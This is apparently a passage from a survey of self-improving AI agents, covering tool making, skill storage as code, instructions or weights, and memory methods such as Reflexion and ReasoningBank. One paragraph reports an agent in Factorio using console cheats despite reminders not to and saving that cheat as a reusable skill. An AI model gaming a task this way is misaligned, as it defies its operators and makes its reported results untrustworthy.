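On Emerald with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the from-scratch version reached every milestone at a median cost of $130. The minimal version reached 98% of them for $215, so the gain was again mainly in cost. The weaker Gemini Flash gained little, as its updating version reached 80% of milestones for $42 and its minimal version 77% for $30. Revision made results worse with Flash-Lite, the weakest of the three, where the minimal version reached 20% of milestones and the self-revising versions no more than 13%. An agent needs a fairly capable model to write good revisions and to use them.

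The evidence for continued revision is weaker. On Emerald with Gemini 3.1 Pro, both versions that inherited a scaffold reached 96–100% of milestones for $110–$140. On Red, the paper's main text describes the updating version as more efficient than the from-scratch version at every milestone, but its appendix contradicts this, describing the updating version as falling behind both the from-scratch and minimal versions. The appendix attributes the poor performance to new, poorly tested sub-agents that displaced the inherited ones.

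Karten and colleagues credit the skill library with most of the improvement over the minimal version. They point out that the agents used navigation skills hundreds of times and that these skills improved. The best ones at first produced routes almost 50% longer than the shortest possible, and later came within 10% of it. However, frequent use doesn't show how much the skills contributed to the overall improvement, and a run with the other three parts switched off would be a better test. The agents never used most of the skills they wrote.

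### Games with hidden rules

Models have also read about Pokémon. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by using small games invented for testing AI. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that the agent sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but gets no rules or stated goal. The score compares how many actions the agent takes on each level with how many were taken by people who were also new to the game. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as those people.

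In a blog post also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten (2026) reports that the agent scored 20.54% on the 25 public games at a cost of $774. Hermes, another agent that can save skills, scored 8.25% at a cost of $5,674 with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Continual Harness took 62% of its actions by running saved skills. In Hermes, 86% of tool calls ran code but only 0.07% saved skills or memories, so it kept rewriting similar scripts.

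Hermes finished more levels than Continual Harness, 70 compared with 64, but took about 15 times as many actions as people did, while Continual Harness took about 1.5 times as many. Part of the gap in actions comes from the test's stopping rules. Continual Harness had to quit a game once it used more than five times the human number of actions on a level, whereas Hermes could continue up to 10,000 actions. The rules also made Hermes more expensive to run, but they are unlikely to explain its lower score, since extra actions gave it more chances to finish levels. Each agent played each game once, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of saved skills from that of other differences between the two harnesses.

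Much higher scores followed within weeks. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined Continual Harness with a Python session that stays open throughout a task, where the model can keep data in variables and start sub-agents by calling a function. The model can add prompt notes, memories, skills and sub-agent descriptions, but can't alter the base prompt. The launch post, also titled *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and Thomas, 2026), reports a score of 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, which the paper presents as a rise from 30%.

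That rise doesn't measure the effect of self-editing, because no run used Prime Agent with its editing functions switched off. The 30% appears to be the 30.2% that ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) for the model in a different harness. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that the reference scores don't isolate the effect of the harness. They first ran the comparison themselves with Claude Code and Codex, but used the scores Anthropic and OpenAI had published because their own were lower.

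The two scores may also come from different games, because Prime Agent played the public set and ARC Prize keeps a separate semi-private set. Scores on the two sets can differ greatly. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public set and 7.78% on the semi-private one.

Other harnesses did as well on the public games with different methods. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. It scored 99% with two Claude models, after rerunning the lower-scoring games with the second model and keeping the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% with Opus 5 and its own agent system, AVO. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set using a standard harness that lets the model keep notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.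 These results show that the harness matters a great deal on these games, but not how much of the benefit comes from letting an agent revise its own harness.

Prime Agent's advantage was also smaller on other tests. Across nine long-context tests, it beat Claude Code on six when both used Opus 5 and beat Codex on six when both used GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly by small margins. In a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, the harness made little difference to the final records, but it changed how the agents worked. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code.

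### A strong model makes the tool and a cheap one uses it

Outside games, making tools can save money as well as time. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe LATM, a method in which GPT-4 writes a Python function for each type of problem and the much cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo uses it.

In one type of problem, the task is to work out the order of five objects from clues such as "the red book is to the left of the blue book". GPT-4 is given three solved examples and writes a function that tries all 120 possible orders and returns the one that fits every clue. It then turns three more solved examples into function calls and checks the answers. LATM packages the function with this second set of examples, which show GPT-3.5 how to turn a question into a call. GPT-3.5 then only has to write the call for each new question, and the function finds the order.

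The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 240 test questions of each type.

| Problem | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Closing brackets correctly | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
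| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

With a tool, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 working alone on four of the six problems. Current models would do far better without tools, but these older results still clearly show how code can let a weaker model use a stronger model's method. A worked explanation by GPT-4 did not have this effect. When GPT-3.5 was given one instead of a function, it scored only 36.8% on the ordering problem.

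Cai and colleagues also tested a dispatcher, a cheap model that decides whether an existing tool fits each new question. It chose the right tool about 95% of the time, but it had only six types of tool to choose from.

*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports a similar division of work, in which Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the public games after learning from manuals written by GPT-5.6, the stronger model. Both models played the same games, so Flash's score doesn't show that it could have worked out the rules by itself.

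### When agents make tools and how long they keep them

LATM makes one tool for many similar problems, while CREATOR, also from 2023, makes a tool for the problem at hand. The survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) lists CREATOR's four steps as creating the tool, deciding how to use it, running it and reflecting on errors. This is meant to let the model work out a general method before dealing with the details of a question. According to *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024), CREATOR's test set has 2,000 problems that existing tools can't easily solve, and ChatGPT reached 75.5% on it when given hints.

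CRAFT, another 2023 system, builds its tools in advance. It collects GPT-4's code solutions to sample problems and rewrites them as general functions, for example by turning specific values into parameters. It keeps a function only if GPT-4 can still solve the original problem with it. This catches mistakes in the rewriting, but doesn't test whether the function works on other problems.

TroVE, published by Zhiruo Wang, Daniel Fried and Graham Neubig in 2024, builds a toolbox of functions while working through a series of problems. For each problem, it generates some programs that use stored functions, some that define a new function and some that do neither. It picks the answer that most programs agree on and regularly deletes functions that are rarely useful. Its toolboxes were 79–98% smaller than those of earlier methods, and its answers were more accurate. A 2025 re-evaluation by Tobias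 Sesterhenn and colleagues suggests that most of the gain in accuracy came from making more attempts, not from the toolbox. When they gave ordinary code generation the same amount of computation on mathematics problems, TroVE's advantage shrank to about one percentage point.

Alita, a 2025 agent for general research tasks, starts with very few tools. When it lacks an ability, it searches for open-source code, writes a tool based on what it finds and tests the tool in a separate environment. It then saves the tool in a standard format that other agents can use. On its first attempt, it correctly answered 75.15% of the validation questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants.

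*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that makes its own tools while working on a software task. It starts with little more than a command line and can write a script whenever one would help. While looking for a bug, for instance, it might write a script that finds every use of a function and shows the surrounding lines. The agent solved 75.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, compared with 70.6% for the simple agent it was based on, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

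### When does a tool pay for itself?

Let *M* be the cost of making a tool, *c* the cost of using it once with a cheap model, and *S* the cost of solving the problem once with a strong model. After *n* problems, the tool has saved money if

*M + nc < nS*, or equivalently *n > M / (S − c)*

When Cai and colleagues wrote their paper, a call to GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5. Suppose a GPT-3.5 call costs one unit, a GPT-4 call costs 15, and making a tool takes six GPT-4 calls, or 90 units. If each problem takes one call, using the tool with GPT-3.5 saves 14 units per problem, so the tool starts saving money overall with the seventh problem. Over 240 problems, the total is 90 + 240 = 330 units, compared with 3,600 for GPT-4 alone.

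Attempts to make a tool can fail. On the ordering problem, GPT-4 produced a working tool in three of five attempts. At that rate, each working tool takes 1.67 attempts on average, which raises *M* to 150 units and moves the break-even point to the eleventh problem.

Mistakes also have a cost. On the ordering problem, GPT-3.5 with the tool is wrong 20.3% of the time, while GPT-4 alone is wrong 11.2% of the time, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. If each wrong answer costs *L* units, the tool saves 14 − 0.091*L* units per problem. With *L* = 100, it saves 4.9 units per problem and pays for itself from the 31st problem. If *L* is more than about 154, roughly the price of ten GPT-4 calls, the tool loses money on every problem. For scheduling meetings, the tool is both cheaper and more accurate, so including the cost of mistakes makes it pay for itself sooner.

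Agents also spend resources on tools they never use. If an agent uses only one in four of the tools it makes, each tool it uses has to save enough to make up for the work of making all four. Continual Harness, for example, never used most of the skills it wrote. On the other hand, an agent that doesn't save its tools may spend *M* repeatedly, as Hermes did by rewriting its scripts.

The same calculation applies within a single task. A script that takes an agent ten minutes to write is worthwhile if it saves one minute on each of 20 searches, even if the agent deletes it afterwards. CREATOR often uses a tool only once, so making the tool is worthwhile only if it leads to better answers.

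### Why a passing test doesn't show that a tool generalises

Running a program gives good evidence only about what it does in the situation tested. The repaired shovel function in the Voyager paper works when the agent is near acacia trees, but its code counts only acacia planks and cuts only acacia logs. In a birch forest, an agent carrying plenty of birch planks would still go looking for an acacia tree. The function could pass its check and enter the library with this fault, even though the prompt had asked for generic code.

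A few tests can easily miss a fault. If a tool gives wrong answers on a fraction *e* of problems, and the tests are a random sample of those problems, the chance that it passes *k* tests is

*(1 − e)ᵏ*

A tool that fails on one problem in five has a 0.8³ = 51% chance of passing three tests, the number LATM used. Retrying raises the risk of keeping a faulty tool. If an agent writes three such tools with independent faults and keeps any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. An agent needs 59 tests to have a 95% chance of catching a tool that fails on one problem in 20.

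This calculation assumes the tests resemble the problems the tool will later be used on. Running the shovel function 59 times among acacia trees would not show whether it works in a birch forest. Tests are more informative when they vary the conditions, as Wang and colleagues did by moving Voyager to a new world.

LATM's tests caught some bad tools. On the harder problems, GPT-3.5 failed as a toolmaker in all five attempts, mainly because its functions were too specific and sometimes worked only on the examples it had seen. The tests were less useful for repairs. Cai and colleagues saw the toolmaker use an error message to correct its mistake only twice in 60 trials.

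A correct tool can still give wrong answers if the agent calls it incorrectly. On the bracket problem, GPT-4 scored 87.5%, while GPT-3.5 scored 92.2% with the same tool. GPT-4 sometimes added closing brackets to the input before passing it to the function, which was supposed to add them.

An agent may even fail to notice that its tool isn't running. Before Continual Harness, the same project had Gemini play Pokémon with some human help. In one run, the agent wanted to fly to the Power Plant and wrote a tool to find it in the menu. It also saved a note telling itself to trust the tool's output. To run the tool, it had to put "tool" in its list of buttons, but it put "Down" instead, so the game only moved the cursor. The agent repeated this mistake 842 times while describing the tool in its reasoning as working. It stopped after three and a half hours, when it had scrolled through every destination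 and found that the Power Plant wasn't listed. A log of which programs had run would have exposed the problem on the first attempt.

A check's reliability also depends on who or what makes the final decision. In Voyager, GPT-4 made that decision by reading the game state, although Li lists the check as a unit test. GPT-4 was sometimes wrong, and once failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. Ordinary tests of a tool's output can also miss problems, such as security vulnerabilities.

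An agent can also write a skill that passes its test by cheating. Karten and colleagues ran Prime Agent in Factorio, a game about building automated factories, where the agent discovered console commands that put materials straight into its machines. It used them despite a recurring reminder not to cheat, then saved the method as a reusable skill. That skill would have passed a test that measured only the factory's output.

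## Should a skill be stored as code, as written instructions or in weights?

Voyager and LATM store skills as code, but an agent can also store them as written instructions or in the model's weights. The choice affects the resources needed to use a skill, how easily somebody can correct it and which other agents can use it.

### One procedure in three forms

As a Python function, the central step of the invoice agent's procedure might look like this:

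```python
from itertools import combinations

def match_invoices(invoices, payments):
    """Match one supplier's invoices to its payments, in cents."""
    unpaid, unexplained = dict(invoices), []
    for amount in payments:
        match = next((ids for size in (1, 2, 3)
                      for ids in combinations(unpaid, size)
                      if sum(unpaid[i] for i in ids) == amount), None)
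        if match is None:
            unexplained.append(amount)
        else:
            for i in match:
                del unpaid[i]
    return unpaid, unexplained
```

For each payment, the function looks for one invoice of the same amount, then for two or three invoices that add up to it. It returns whatever is left over.

The same agent could keep the whole procedure in a SKILL.md file:

```markdown
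---
name: invoice-matching
description: Matches supplier invoices to bank payments. Use at
  month's end, when a new bank export arrives.
---
1. Run scripts/read_export.py on the bank's file.
2. Subtract each credit note from the invoice it refers to.
3. Run scripts/match_invoices.py for each supplier.
4. If anything is left over, look for an explanation in the payment
   reference or the supplier's emails.
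5. Never write off a difference. List it for the accountant.
```

Step 4 would be hard to program, because explanations in emails can take any form. Step 3 leaves the arithmetic to the function.

The third form has no text to show. A developer would collect invoices and payments from past months, along with the results that the accountant approved, and train the model to produce those results. Each training step changes the weights slightly to reduce the error:

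*θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)*

Here *θ* stands for the weights alone, *L* is the error on the examples, *∇L(θ)* is how the error changes with each weight, and *η* is the step size. After enough steps, the agent could match invoices without any instructions, but nobody could identify which weights contain the rule about credit notes.

| | Function | SKILL.md file | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each use | One short call | The model reads the instructions and works through the steps | Nothing extra to read, but training costs more at the start |
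| Editing | Change a line | Change a sentence | Train again |
| Inspection | Read the code | Read the text | Watch what the model does |
| Testing | Run it on known cases | See whether the agent does better with it | Test the model on new and old tasks |
| Use by another model | Any model that can call it in a suitable environment | Any model that can read and follow it | Only a compatible base model |

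The rows on editing, inspection, testing and use by other models largely follow Li's comparison of published systems. Inspection is useful even for a function that passes its tests. For example, the code above shows that the function accepts the first set of invoices with the right total, even if another set has the same total. The written instructions are just as easy to read, but the model may not follow step 5.

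### What a SKILL.md folder contains

Anthropic introduced the SKILL.md format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder that must contain a SKILL.md file. The file starts with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters, followed by instructions in any layout. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

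Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that its model, Claude, loads this material in three stages:

1. The name and description of every skill are in the context window from the start, at about 100 tokens per skill.
2. When a request matches a description, Claude reads the instructions in that SKILL.md file, which should take up fewer than 5,000 tokens.
3. Claude opens other files only if the task needs them. It can run a script without reading it, so that only the script's output enters the context window.

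Suppose an agent has 100 skills, each with the full 5,000 tokens of instructions. Loading everything at the start would take

*100 × (100 + 5,000) = 510,000 tokens*

Loading in stages, with one skill in use, takes

*100 × 100 + 5,000 = 15,000 tokens*

The saving is 97%. If each skill's instructions were only 1,000 tokens long, the totals would be 110,000 and 11,000, a saving of 90%. But the descriptions alone would take 500,000 tokens for 5,000 skills, so a library of that size needs a separate way to search it.

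Loading in stages also makes the description important. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description, because the agent can't tell from it when to use the skill. If the invoice skill's description didn't mention bank exports, the agent might never open the file, however good the instructions were.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives sorting a list as an example of a task better done by a script. A model that writes out the sorted list token by token uses far more computation than a sorting program and is less reliable.

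A skill's scripts may need changes to run on another platform, although Anthropic says that skills can work on any platform that adopts the standard. The specification lets each platform decide which programming languages to support, and the software developer Simon Willison describes it as tiny and heavily under-specified in *Agent Skills* (2025). Anthropic's own products also differ. Scripts can use the internet in Claude Code but not through the company's programming interface, so a script that looks up exchange rates would fail there.

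### Does code work better than text?

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) directly compared skills stored as code with skills stored as written instructions. It tested three agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites for shopping, discussion, software development and other purposes. One agent learned nothing between tasks, one used Agent Workflow Memory, which saves written procedures, and one used the paper's method, Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which saves Python functions.

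Once a language model judges that the agent has completed a task, ASI has the model turn parts of the trajectory into functions and rewrite the trajectory to call them. In one example, the agent had searched a shop's reviews for the word "satisfied" and reported the answer, 2. Replaying the whole rewritten trajectory would give 2 even if the new search function did nothing, so ASI deletes everything after the last function call and has the agent finish the task itself. It keeps a function only if the judge accepts the result, the agent has used the function, and every call to a new function has changed the page.

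| Agent | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No learned skills | 32.7% | 5.6 |
| Written skills | 36.3% | 5.9 |
| Functions | 40.4% | 5.0 |

The paper's headline gains of 23.5% and 11.3% are relative. In percentage points, functions beat no learning by 7.7 and written skills by 4.1.

The functions differed from the written skills in that ASI had tested them and the agent could call each one as a single action. Wang and colleagues measured the two effects separately on the shopping site. With untested written skills, the agent's success rate was 32.6%. With tested functions that it could read but not call, the rate was 36.4%, held down partly by the agent's repeated attempts to call them. Rewriting the same functions as text raised the rate to 39.0%, and making them callable gave 40.1%.

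Testing therefore accounts for 6.4 of the 7.5 points between the worst and best versions. The paper's main results give a higher figure for written skills on this site, 34.8%, but even with that figure, testing would explain most of the gap. This suggests that code helped mainly because ASI could run it and reject what failed. Written instructions can be nearly as effective once they have been checked, although in this experiment that was possible only because they had started as code.

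Storing skills as callable functions helps more in long tasks. When the agent had to change both a billing and a shipping address, it needed 4 steps with functions and 27 with written instructions. Without learned skills, it reached its 50-step limit before finishing.

Functions can also be too specific. On the website of the American retailer Target, the agent could reuse its product-search function, but its sorting function was written for a drop-down menu and the site used a side panel. Agents usually noticed the mismatch and avoided the function. In small tests on real websites, with ten tasks per site, agents did better with functions than with written skills on shopping and discussion sites, but slightly better with written skills on maps.

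Storing skills as code doesn't automatically save money, either. In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods with GPT-5.4 mini in three simulated worlds where the agent could not repeat a task. This ruled out ASI's usual test, so they ran ASI without it, and its token use rose in all three worlds as untested functions piled up. Their own method, SpeedRunner, has a coding agent search the logs after every ten tasks, repair or delete functions, and hide minor ones from the acting agent. In BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms, SpeedRunner raised success from about 67% to nearly 100% and cut output tokens to about an eighth.

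The advantage varied by environment. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, a method that revised written advice succeeded as often as SpeedRunner, but it didn't reduce token use. In Crafter, a survival game, every method made less than 30% of the possible progress.

### Training a skill into the weights

Training all the weights of a large model is expensive and produces a complete new copy of it. A low-rank adapter, a method that Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

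*W′ = W + BA*

*W* is one of the model's tables of weights. If it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. *B* could have 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and *A* could have 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as *W*, but *B* and *A* together contain only 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own training material for such adapters. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

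1. The model reads a passage and writes several alternative lists of its implications.
2. For each list, SEAL trains an adapter on the passage and the list.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. SEAL uses the list that led to the best answers as an example of how to write such lists, and trains the model on it.

The SEAL paper calls each list a self-edit, although the lasting change is the weight update that follows. The paper tests SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 200 new passages.

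| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's lists before SEAL | 39.7% |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's lists after SEAL | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so how the training material is written matters a great deal. After SEAL, the small model wrote material about as useful as that of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. These results come from updating the model separately for each passage. When one update covered all 200 passages, the score was 43.8%.

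In a second experiment, a model chose how to vary the examples in visual puzzles and which training settings to use. The share of its choices that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%, but Zweiger and colleagues tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had selected because this kind of training could solve them.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but SEAL limits it to training data and settings. SEAL also needs questions with known answers, and testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because each test involves training a model. When SEAL applied one update after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, a mild case of catastrophic forgetting.

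### Learning a new skill without losing old ones

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reduced forgetting by using a model as its own teacher. The teacher and the student are almost the same model, but only the teacher sees a worked example. For the invoice agent, the student would see this month's invoices and payments, and the teacher would also see the accountant's solution. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's.

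The method is equivalent to reinforcement learning with this reward for each token:

*r = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)*

Here *x* is the task and the answer so far, *c* is the worked example, *y* is the next token, and *π* is the probability the model assigns to *y*. If the teacher assigns a token a probability of 0.6 and the student assigns it 0.2, the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. If the teacher assigns it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the reward is about −1.39. Nobody has to design a separate reward, but each training task needs a worked example.

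Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the worked example word for word, including stylistic features unrelated to the task. Self-distillation trains the model on answers it wrote itself, so the training is less likely to change unrelated behavior.

The table shows results for three skills, again with a version of Qwen2.5-7B. In each cell, the first number is the percentage score on the new skill, and the second is the average on six tests of older abilities.

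| New skill | Before training | After fine-tuning | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Using software tools | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with self-distillation learned more and forgot much less than those trained with fine-tuning. One model also learned all three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones. However, some losses don't show in the averages. After training on chemistry, the score for following precise instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with self-distillation and to 35.3 with fine-tuning. The larger drop is a serious problem for an agent that depends on written rules.

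The method took about four times as long as fine-tuning, and it needs a model that can learn from an example in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model scored lower with this method than with fine-tuning, but a 14-billion-parameter model scored seven points higher.

Later work has questioned how well the method balances learning and retention. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that the method favours new learning because it trains the student to match the teacher completely, and proposes a way to set how far the student should move towards the teacher. In a mathematical analysis, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds little difference between self-distillation and fine-tuning when a model learns only one task, which implies that the main reason to choose self-distillation is retention.

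Some companies already update deployed models using data on how people use them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in 2025 that it trained its edit-suggestion model on whether programmers accepted or rejected the suggestions, and that it released new versions several times a day. Cursor trains one shared model centrally, unlike an agent that changes its own weights after each task.

### Two speeds of learning

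Two-speed systems save new lessons as text or code immediately, then train the model's weights on the accumulated experience. Li places MetaClaw and SKILL0 in this group. MetaClaw keeps its quickly changing skills in SKILL.md files, and SKILL0 eventually stores its skills in an adapter. SAGE, a related system, combines reinforcement learning with a library of Python functions and uses the environment's reward to evaluate the functions.

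Training a skill into the weights can make a mistake much harder to remove. Suppose the invoice agent follows its rule of ignoring differences of less than 20 euros for a year, and the developer then trains the model on that year's approved reconciliations. When the accountant finds the rule and deletes it from the agent's notes, the agent may keep ignoring small differences because the training examples taught it to. The developer would have to restore an earlier version of the weights or train again without the affected months. Training on an agent's own experience can also weaken its safety behaviour.

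Shenfeld and colleagues observed a harmless version of this effect. Their teacher was given a text and sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text...". The student learned to use the phrase even when it had no text. The researchers largely fixed this by excluding the first few tokens of each answer from training, but that wouldn't remove a mistaken rule that affects the whole answer.

A system can try to remove bad skills before training on their results. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFORGE*, first have the untrained model attempt tasks with an initial library of written skills. For each skill, they calculate

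*f = C / U*

where *U* is the number of attempts in which the agent retrieved the skill and *C* is the number of those that succeeded. They retire skills with low scores, then fine-tune the model only on successful attempts that didn't involve a retired skill. During the reinforcement learning that follows, they keep updating the scores and have a language model rewrite skills with middling ones.

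Skills that work at first can stop being useful. Of 318 skills retired during training, 57.2% had once scored at least 0.7, the threshold for counting as stable. Ge and colleagues attribute this to changes in the model, which can stop benefiting from advice that used to help it.

The score also gives every retrieved skill full credit for a success, whether or not the skill contributed to it. If a supplier overcharged the company in only one month of the year, and the accountant noticed, the 20-euro rule would score 11/12, or 0.92. The filter would keep the rule, and the model would train on the 11 months in which the rule did no harm.

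## How do agents learn from past episodes?

Like SKILLFORGE, agents that write lessons from past attempts can credit the wrong action, because a trajectory records what happened but not which action caused the outcome. They also have to decide where else the lesson applies.

### From a failed attempt to a lesson

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic method, which doesn't change the model's weights. An agent attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a reflection on what went wrong, and tries the same task again with the reflection in its prompt.

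One of the tests used ALFWorld, a text game that simulates household tasks. In one episode, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, which had a mug and a lamp. It took the mug but overlooked the lamp and moved on to desk 2. Desk 2 had no lamp, but the agent wrote that it had found one and tried twice to use it. Nothing happened, and the agent failed the task.

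In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to start there. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and completed the task.

With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 rounds. The same agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points lower. Reflections also helped with questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, though in that test the agent was told after each try whether its answer was correct. They didn't help in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Shinn and colleagues stopped that experiment after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving or writing useful reflections.

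Retrying the same task makes learning easier. The game puts the lamp back on desk 1 before the second attempt, so a note about its location is enough to find it, but that note would be useless in a different room.

### Lessons for new tasks

In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an agent practises on one set of tasks and then gets a single try at each new task. During practice, the agent retries failed tasks as in Reflexion. GPT-4 then builds a list of rules by comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task and looking for patterns in successes on different tasks. Each rule starts with a score of two, which GPT-4 can raise by upvoting or editing the rule, or lower by downvoting it. ExpeL deletes a rule when its score reaches zero.

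For each new task, the agent receives the whole list of rules and the successful trajectories from the most similar practice tasks. The table shows success rates with GPT-3.5 as the acting model.

| What the agent receives | Wikipedia questions | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from practice | 28% | 40% |
| Rules | 36% | 50% |
| Similar trajectories | 31% | 55% |
| Both | 39% | 59% |

Rules helped more with the questions, while examples helped more in ALFWorld, where the agent has to use specific commands. One ALFWorld rule was to consider what an item is normally used for when searching for it. With the rules, the agent first looked for a pan on the stove instead of in drawers and cabinets.

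Some rules worked on a different kind of task. GPT-4 rewrote the rules from the Wikipedia questions for an agent that checks factual claims, and the agent's success rate rose from 63% to 70%. When GPT-4 had no examples of the new task to guide the rewriting, the rate rose only to 65%.

Other methods store experience in different forms. Synapse saves whole trajectories of successful attempts and shows them to the agent as examples. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) describes a method that extracts reusable workflows, such as the general steps for finding a product on a shopping site. According to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), this keeps the memory compact because it grows with the variety of workflows, not the number of attempts.

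Dynamic Cheatsheet, which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model update a shared set of notes after each problem without seeing the correct answer. The notes can include strategies and code. In Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99% once it had found and saved a Python solution. The saved program was effectively a tool, and its output was easy to check.

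### ReasoningBank

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a memory of short written strategies drawn from both successes and failures. Each memory item has a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. The memory starts empty, and the agent works through a series of tasks as follows:

1. ReasoningBank finds the earlier task whose embedding is most similar to that of the new one and adds its lessons to the prompt. At each step, the agent has to state whether it will use each lesson.
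2. After the attempt, the same model judges whether the agent succeeded. It sees the request, the agent's actions, the final state of the web page and the agent's answer, but not the correct answer.
3. If it judges the attempt a success, the model writes down why the approach worked. Otherwise, it writes down what went wrong and how to prevent it. It can write up to three items, which should be general enough to use on other websites.
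4. ReasoningBank adds the items to the memory. It doesn't merge or delete any.

In one task, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. Using lessons that ReasoningBank had stored from earlier tasks, it opened the full order history and found the right date.

The table shows success rates on 684 WebArena tasks.

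| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Whole trajectories (Synapse) | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Workflows (Agent Workflow Memory) | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| Strategies (ReasoningBank) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

All three kinds of memory used the same retrieval method and never deleted anything, so the comparison isolates the effect of what they stored. With Flash, ReasoningBank used 4% more tokens per task than the agent without memory, while Synapse used 15% more and Agent Workflow Memory 17% more. ReasoningBank also raised the success rate on the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, from 34.2% to 38.8% with Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Pro.

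Ouyang and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from learning from failures, using WebArena's 187 shopping tasks. The agent succeeded on 39.0% of tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes, and 49.7% when it also had lessons from failures, a further gain of only six tasks. With Agent Workflow Memory, including failures lowered the success rate from 44.4% to 42.2%. A workflow is a procedure to follow, so one taken from a failed attempt can lead the agent to repeat the mistake.

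Retrieving more lessons also made results worse. Success on the shopping tasks fell from 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task to 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. Extra lessons may be irrelevant or contradict each other.

### Which action made the difference?

Deciding which actions caused an outcome is called credit assignment, and the mug episode shows how an agent can get it wrong. The agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp first. But on the successful attempt, it again took the mug before using the lamp, so the order can't explain the failure. The agent had failed because it overlooked one lamp and imagined another. Its reflection probably helped because it included the lamp's location, even though the explanation was wrong.

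ExpeL pairs failed attempts with successful ones because comparing them can rule out invented explanations for the failures. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the agent's own reflections along with these pairs, the agent's success rate on the Wikipedia questions fell from 39% to 29%, almost as low as without learning. They suggest that invented explanations in the reflections misled GPT-4.

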